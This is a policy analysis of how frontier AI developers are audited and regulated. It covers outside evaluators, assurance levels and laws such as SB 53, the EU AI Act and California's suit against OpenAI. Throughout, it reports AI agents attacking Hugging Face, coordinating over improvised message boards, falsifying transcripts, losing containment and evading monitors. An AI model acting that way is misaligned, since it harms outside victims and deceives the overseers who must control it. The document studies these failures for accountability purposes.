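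A direct line to the board would also help, because directors would no longer depend entirely on executives to tell them how well the safety framework was working. A finding with a named owner and a deadline is also harder to forget than a colleague's message raising a concern.

But the auditor would still be an employee. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may regard a fully internal audit as "marking one's own homework". The more serious problem is that the board can ignore a finding it disagrees with, and the public would probably never hear of it. An auditor who disclosed the finding outside the company might be accused of mishandling confidential information, as were the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. Protecting the auditor from management helps only if the board will stand up to management, and OpenAI's board could not do that for long in 2023.

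Internal auditors also work from standards that the company has largely chosen. They can establish that staff followed the safety framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass the audit. Their reports also wouldn't change how much of the losses from a disaster the company would bear. If the company hired an outside firm instead, the auditors would no longer be its employees, but it would still choose and pay them. Outside AI evaluators have the same problem.

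There is still a good case for creating the function, because it would be cheap compared with a training run and would make honest companies more competent. It would do less to restrain a company whose leaders had already decided to take the risk.

### How far the comparisons hold

The Gujarat reform depended on an agreed quantity to measure and a legal limit on it. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but an AI model's score depends far more on how testers set up the test, and there is no agreed threshold for danger. An outsider could still recheck simpler claims, such as whether monitors were running. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that without good standards, audits of AI companies could become a "checkbox exercise". The comparison with other industries therefore probably makes AI audits look easier than they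 would be.

The speed at which AI systems change makes this problem worse. A chemical plant or a certified aircraft changes slowly enough for a report to stay useful for months or years, but Brundage and colleagues expect some findings about an AI system to become misleading within days or weeks. They propose stating the conditions under which each finding holds and letting it lapse when those conditions change. That seems sensible, but someone would have to watch for the changes.

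Frontier AI also has less data on failures. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required thousands of plants to report their emissions every year. No similar register covers unauthorised acts by AI agents, and only a few companies train frontier models. But agents leave detailed logs, and an outsider with access to them could study far more near misses than a nuclear inspector sees.

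The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing knew more, and the FAA then knew too little to notice what Boeing had not told it. AI developers have an even greater advantage in expertise over outsiders. That is a reason to use their staff's knowledge, as Congress did in aviation when it kept delegation, but it also makes it more important that those staff can speak to an outsider without risking their jobs.

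Nuclear power looks like the most encouraging model for AI because both industries have few companies and a shared fear of disaster. One AI company's accident could bring new regulation for all of them. But AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment in a way that nuclear operators did not, and a rival's accident might also win them business. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would have to ask companies to reveal their worst failures to their closest competitors. Nuclear operators shared theirs under a regulator that could shut down a reactor.

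## Do outside evaluators supply the missing independence?

Outside evaluators are not employees of the developer they examine, but that alone does not make them independent. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms too, and many of them invented readings while the plants chose and paid them. Six questions give a better idea of an evaluator's independence:

- Who selects the evaluator?
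- Who pays for the work?
- Who decides what the work covers?
- What can the evaluator see?
- Who decides what the public may read?
- What happens after a bad finding?

METR has tested models for several developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of its earlier position. It had tried out informal evaluations before launches, and companies had given it some non-public access and free computing, but none had formally committed to giving it access. In 2026 the terms became more explicit, and developers began to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to non-public systems, records or staff.

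### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a METR contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August for two days each. On the last visit, it supplied fuller records because they had pointed out gaps. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report. OpenAI deserves credit for responding this way, but the investigators had no right to the extra days.

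OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first message board in May and the training that had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The investigation was about the agents, so it was not designed to judge why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue.

METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. That is less than OpenAI was spending a day to search its own records. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Since OpenAI supplied the credits, at least some of the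 analysis presumably ran on OpenAI's models. A model from the same family as the agents under investigation might share their blind spots, so this weakened the investigation's method as well as its independence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR had secured the right to describe the terms of its work and to state whether the redactions mattered. It says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so METR paraphrased others, and readers have to trust those paraphrases.

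METR admits in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee did not remove this pressure, because METR can raise money elsewhere but can get access to OpenAI's records only from OpenAI.

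The same two organisations tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer on less open terms. Each sent one researcher, who was accompanied on site by OpenAI staff and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. The two exercises show that how open an evaluation is depends heavily on what the evaluator manages to negotiate each time.

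### Anthropic and Accenture

Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Six days later the company named the first, the consulting firm Accenture. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic says its plan will give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which is much of an internal auditor's job. But Anthropic was still working out many of the details, and it noted that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture's freedom to publish an unwelcome finding therefore depends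 on its agreement with Anthropic.

Selection and payment are much weaker points. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Under an earlier agreement, 30,000 people were to be trained on Claude to help Accenture's clients adopt it, and in March Accenture announced a security product built on Claude. It also expected its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other main AI partners to more than double within a year, according to El Financiero's *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (2026).

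Accenture therefore profits when its clients trust Claude. If its evaluators reported that a new model was dangerous, Accenture could lose sales even without pressure from Anthropic.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture plainly fails the condition on other business, but nothing reported suggests that it fails the others.

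Anthropic defends the arrangement as a start. It considers the work too urgent to wait for a better system, and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and Accenture planned to work for other developers. With several developers as clients, Accenture would depend less on any one of them, but it would still have a stake in the industry's growth.

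METR was in talks to take part, at its own expense, in some of the work at Anthropic. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money, but not the concern about friendships and shared opinions, which are hard to avoid in such a small field.

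### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would also get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
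| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-on planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
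| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will get code, training data and unfinished versions of models to question. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

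The same principle applies to Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish anything based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But if nobody wrote a warning down, Apollo may have no other way to establish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

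Apollo can suggest employees it would like to meet. If someone not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An assessor who met only approved staff might never have heard from the team that saw agents using a message board in May.

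Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. thezvi welcomes the investigations but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

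OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

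The critics are right that this falls short of what Altman promised, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without clearing it with management. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but OpenAI could have offered better terms. The company conceded in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in October METR proposed access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions.

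Scope matters because even an honest, thorough evaluator can report only on what it examines. Suppose a company has 20 training runs and one went badly wrong. An evaluator who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including the bad one. If the company picks the five, it can make that chance zero. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is easy to defend, because that run may well carry the most risk. But the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and a company may not know in advance which run will cause trouble.

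Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the public will still learn less from its work than from an assessment written for outsiders.

Anthropic has announced a broad remit for an evaluator with serious conflicts of interest. OpenAI has mostly chosen evaluators with fewer known conflicts, but has given them narrow remits. Giving METR or Apollo the remit Anthropic described would be better than either company's arrangement.

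### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for firmer terms is the January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage used to run OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now heads AVERI, which launched the same month, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI is a nonprofit that works on standards and policy for AI audits but does not conduct them. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

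An audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the main public product without examining a riskier internal model. A public service might also be well protected while the servers that store the model weights are not.

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

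| Level | Length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible when (estimate from January 2026) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
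| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or break well-studied encryption | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests one system from outside and reads selected documents. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that the model being tested is the one the company has deployed. These checks could reveal sloppy work or selective reporting of results, but probably not a careful deception.

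An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. AAL-4 would add inspections at short notice and checks on the computing hardware, enough to verify a treaty between rival states. The costs are very uncertain. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are too, and they assumed that large investments would begin soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

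The 2026 arrangements don't match these levels exactly. METR's investigators at OpenAI read raw reasoning transcripts, which is deep access for such a short visit, but they relied on OpenAI to assemble the transcripts. Apollo's four months of access to code and training data look like AAL-2, but only for the claims Apollo is examining. None of the arrangements comes near AAL-3, so the auditor has to assume that the company is not deceiving it. That assumption is least safe when the company badly wants a particular answer.

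Findings also need expiry conditions. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and the public summary came out three months later, so nobody could use it to judge the monitors in place by then. The paper's proposed conditions would tie each certificate to a named model version, safety settings and type of deployment.

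Different findings would stay valid for different lengths of time. Auditors might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automated checks. Which changes should cancel a certificate is still an unsolved question. If any small update could cancel one, no certificate would last long, but a loose rule would let the company change a great deal without a new audit.

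The paper also proposes a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Without such a body, a developer could look for a lenient auditor, and strict auditors could lose business. The paper separately calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they audit. These are meant to replace arrangements like Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture.

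The paper's dozens of contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could get more work if companies adopted its ideas. They are also among the few people who have tried to do this work, and the proposal would put stricter rules on them as well as on developers.

### Secrets, money and people

The Straits Times reports that companies worry embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable, especially when one evaluator works for several competitors. Attackers can also target the evaluators themselves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

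Some arrangements reduce the danger without giving up access. Investigators can work on site with the company's devices, as METR did, or a company can show its most sensitive material only to a small group under strict confidentiality terms. Technology can also hide the evaluator's tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its models to pass them. According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind staff have described an evaluation in which Google cannot see the test prompts. An earlier trial of a similar approach with Anthropic and AISI covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

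Money seems to be less of a problem than it was. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. If an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, that would pay for about 71 audits, though METR also needs the money for research and investigations. Larger sums still come from companies with a stake in the results. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion.

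Qualified people are much harder to find. The estimate of a few dozen testing organisations worldwide includes groups doing anything from short capability tests to work inside companies. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so barring all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that other specialists should disclose theirs. A consulting firm can hire quickly, which is probably the best argument for bringing in Accenture, but new recruits will need time to learn to recognise a misleading test or a missing log.

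### What outsiders add without a veto

Outside evaluators can improve a company's safety work even when they have no power over its decisions. Their tests of OpenAI's monitors found flaws that the company then said it had patched. METR found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in a similar three-week exercise, published in March 2026. Companies benefit even when evaluators publish very little, because they can fix a flaw without disclosing it.

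Evaluators can also publicly disagree with a company about the strength of its evidence, even when they accept its conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would probably not have been enough on its own to convince it that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR accepted that conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff and ask them better questions.

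Such reviews often arrive late. METR first published that one in May, about three months after Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report followed in October and November. Late reviews may improve the next risk report, but they cannot influence decisions the company has already made.

A single evaluator can also compare companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, as Brundage and colleagues note, but a company's own team would struggle to get such access to three rivals at once. But xAI did not take part in the METR assessment, and a developer with something to hide can decline.

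Brundage and colleagues argue that in a mature system, auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would be useful if customers, insurers or regulators acted on the auditor's report. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, a refusal mainly brings a company some bad publicity, and confidentiality terms may prevent even that.

The evaluators also have little control over what happens after a bad finding. If Apollo finds during its four months that a model is trying to evade control, it can tell OpenAI at once and later publish its conclusions, subject to any redactions. But OpenAI still decides whether to stop using the model and whether to invite Apollo back.

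## What does the law require, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI can't withdraw from a law the way it can end its agreements with outside assessors. By late 2026, several governments had passed or proposed laws for frontier developers, and most of these laws concern information. They can require a company to publish its safety rules, follow them, report serious incidents, give an auditor access, or stop an activity.

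| Duty | In force in November 2026 | Takes effect later | Proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | None |
| Follow the rules | EU AI Act; SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord (internal controls) |
| Report serious incidents | EU AI Act; SB 53 | RAISE Act | OpenAI's own disclosure framework |
| Admit an outside auditor | EU AI Act, if the European Commission demands it | Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress); White House Accord |
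| Stop | EU AI Act, for models on the European market | None | None |

### Europe: the power to recall a model

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including adversarially; assess and reduce the risks; protect the models from theft; and report serious incidents without undue delay.

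Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it have to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. It must send its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can at least read the reasoning and disagree.

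The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that may include source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

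These powers depend on a company putting its model on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service. One of its recitals (explanatory passages) also exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so lawyers could argue either way. If a company sells a model in Europe, its risk assessment must include risks from development. A model that stays internal, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the Act. An order to recall a model from the European market would also not stop a training run in the United States.

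### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

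These companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still weaken it, but if they change it materially, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. No official has to approve the framework, so a company with weak rules can comply fully. But a company now breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

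SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the European rules do. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of such risks, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control so far, injured nobody, so it doesn't qualify on that ground. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some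 transcripts in July, so a prosecutor might argue that the attack qualifies as deception.

California's Office of Emergency Services cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. In 2024, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of its RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it. The amended act resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

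Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days. At that rate, developers will release about four more major models before the audits can begin.

### How large the penalties are

A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly the scale of the largest AI companies, would earn $1 million in 13 minutes.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time in which such a company earns it |
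|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 to 39 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, or $400,000 for 80 violations by each of two defendants | 5 minutes |

Only the European fine is large enough to matter much by itself. In the earlier invented example, a delay cost the company $200 million, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. But fines for multiple violations can add up, and a company found to have lied about safety could lose customers.

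The last row depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California's courts used this kind of counting in a case about pelvic mesh implants, where they counted individual misleading communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

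### How independent verification would work

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) explains that these outside experts would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model, and Gillian Hadfield is the law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust.

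California's SB 813 set out a detailed procedure when it was introduced in 2025, under a different name for the organisations:

1. An organisation applies to the attorney general with a plan for testing models, setting acceptable levels of risk and staying independent of the industry.
2. If the plan is good enough, the attorney general designates the organisation.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses one of the designated organisations. It doesn't have to seek certification at all.
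4. The organisation checks the developer's work against the plan, monitors it afterwards and can withdraw the certificate.
5. The attorney general can revoke the designation if the organisation stops following its plan, loses its independence or uses outdated methods.

In that version, a certificate gave the developer an affirmative defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also reduces their losses in a disaster. In the earlier example, the company bore $5 billion of the loss and delayed a launch only if the chance of disaster was above 4%. If a certificate cut its share to $2 billion, it would delay only if the chance was above 10%. The public would still gain if the verifier made disasters much less likely, but would be worse off than with no verifier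 at all if the verifier was careless.

Freedman and Hadfield do not claim any such protection for the federal bill. They think verification will work more like a financial audit, as a sign of credibility that customers and insurers come to expect. They also argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic's, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems five days before OpenAI did. Their argument is stronger when the victim does not notice the break-in.

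Who chooses the verifier would matter a great deal, because a developer free to choose among several IVOs could look for the most lenient, unless the government was willing to revoke licences. Certification did not keep the auditors in Gujarat honest. AB 1405, another California bill introduced in 2025, addressed part of this problem: it would make people who carry out AI audits required by state law enrol with a state agency, and let the public report misconduct to that agency.

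### What protection whistleblowers have

Outsiders may learn that a company has broken its own rules only if an employee tells them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and report on those concerns to their directors.

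SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report illegal conduct to the government. SB 53 also limits protection to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the report, which excludes reports to outside evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say they lost their jobs over what they had told outside safety organisations. They would have had a much better claim to protection if they had given the same information to the attorney general.

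The California attorney general's office has invited anyone with information relevant to its case against OpenAI to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, the attorney general, filed that case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI's non-profit foundation and the company it controls. Reuters reports that it is the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

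In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on two laws older than SB 53, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The caption cites both but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

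California's Unfair Competition Law can make a company's voluntary promises enforceable without a law on AI. Bonta argues under this law that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. He alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. California has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, not that the company intended to deceive them.

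The nuisance claim is more unusual. A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI can answer that testers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The court would have to separate the risks that testing requires from those that better precautions would have avoided. OpenAI has published a list of its own failures, which makes that distinction easier for the state to draw.

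Foreseeability is likely to be important. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's point that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI staff also saw warning signs from late May. But general warnings do not prove that anyone expected this attack. Bonta also writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's account is that its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents.

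Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the figure that drew most attention. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 similar attacks. But a loss of control may do no damage outside the company, and OpenAI has not published a list of the incidents. OpenAI also says it notified more than 100 organisations, which is consistent with Bonta's figure because one incident can affect several organisations.

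OpenAI objects to being singled out and denies stonewalling the investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California responds to the last claim by citing the break-in at the Australian health statistics portal. That break-in was serious, but it apparently exposed no patients' records, so it does not clearly refute Pusateri.

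California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, pay penalties and give up any profits gained from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. OpenAI says it already monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so such an order might require little new, but it would prevent OpenAI from dropping that monitoring when it became expensive. A judge could also restrict a particular kind of testing, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a regulator do.

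California benefits financially from the industry it is suing. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. That makes the lawsuit somewhat more surprising, and it could also make the state more willing to accept a quick settlement.

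### Other lawsuits and the federal investigation

Four nonprofits have sued a wider group of developers under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies as defendants. The alleged incidents include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

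Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same counsel. The cases concern alleged harm to ChatGPT's users and would not directly test how OpenAI trains or contains its agents.

Fifteen states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow. The demand is useful even if no state sues, because deleted logs can't be recovered. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. But the main model was internal, and that distinction might matter in court because many legal duties begin at release.

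The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The commission can demand documents and act against deceptive claims. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one that later breaks an order. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

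Federal criminal law seems hard to apply here. The main hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nothing public indicates that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The White House Accord

Unlike these laws, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Its terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so they go further than SB 53, which does not require an audit. But a company that ignored the accord would face no fine under it, and nobody could use it to order a halt.

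The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely tells customers that it has an independent auditor under the accord, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat that as deception. The accord would then work much as OpenAI's safety promises do in Bonta's case. But the vaguer the company's description of its promise, the harder it is to prove false.

### More compliance staff, or more evidence?

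Sceptics can reasonably say that these laws will mostly enlarge compliance departments. SB 53 requires a framework, reports and an internal channel. A company can produce all of these without changing how it trains or tests a model, which is the cosmetic compliance Krawiec described. Large developers can easily afford the staff, and they still write the rules they have to follow.

The law also gives a company a reason to promise less. If prosecutors can use a precise commitment against it, its lawyers will prefer "may consider" to "will". Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, which may make other companies more reluctant to publish their own. A duty to report incidents helps because failing to report one is also a violation, but only if the law's definition of an incident covers it. SB 53's definition leaves out many losses of control.

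The law can, however, punish false statements and compel the disclosure of evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. None of the outside evaluators described earlier could compel OpenAI to hand over evidence. A court could obtain the messages in which staff decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, and lawyers could question those staff under oath.

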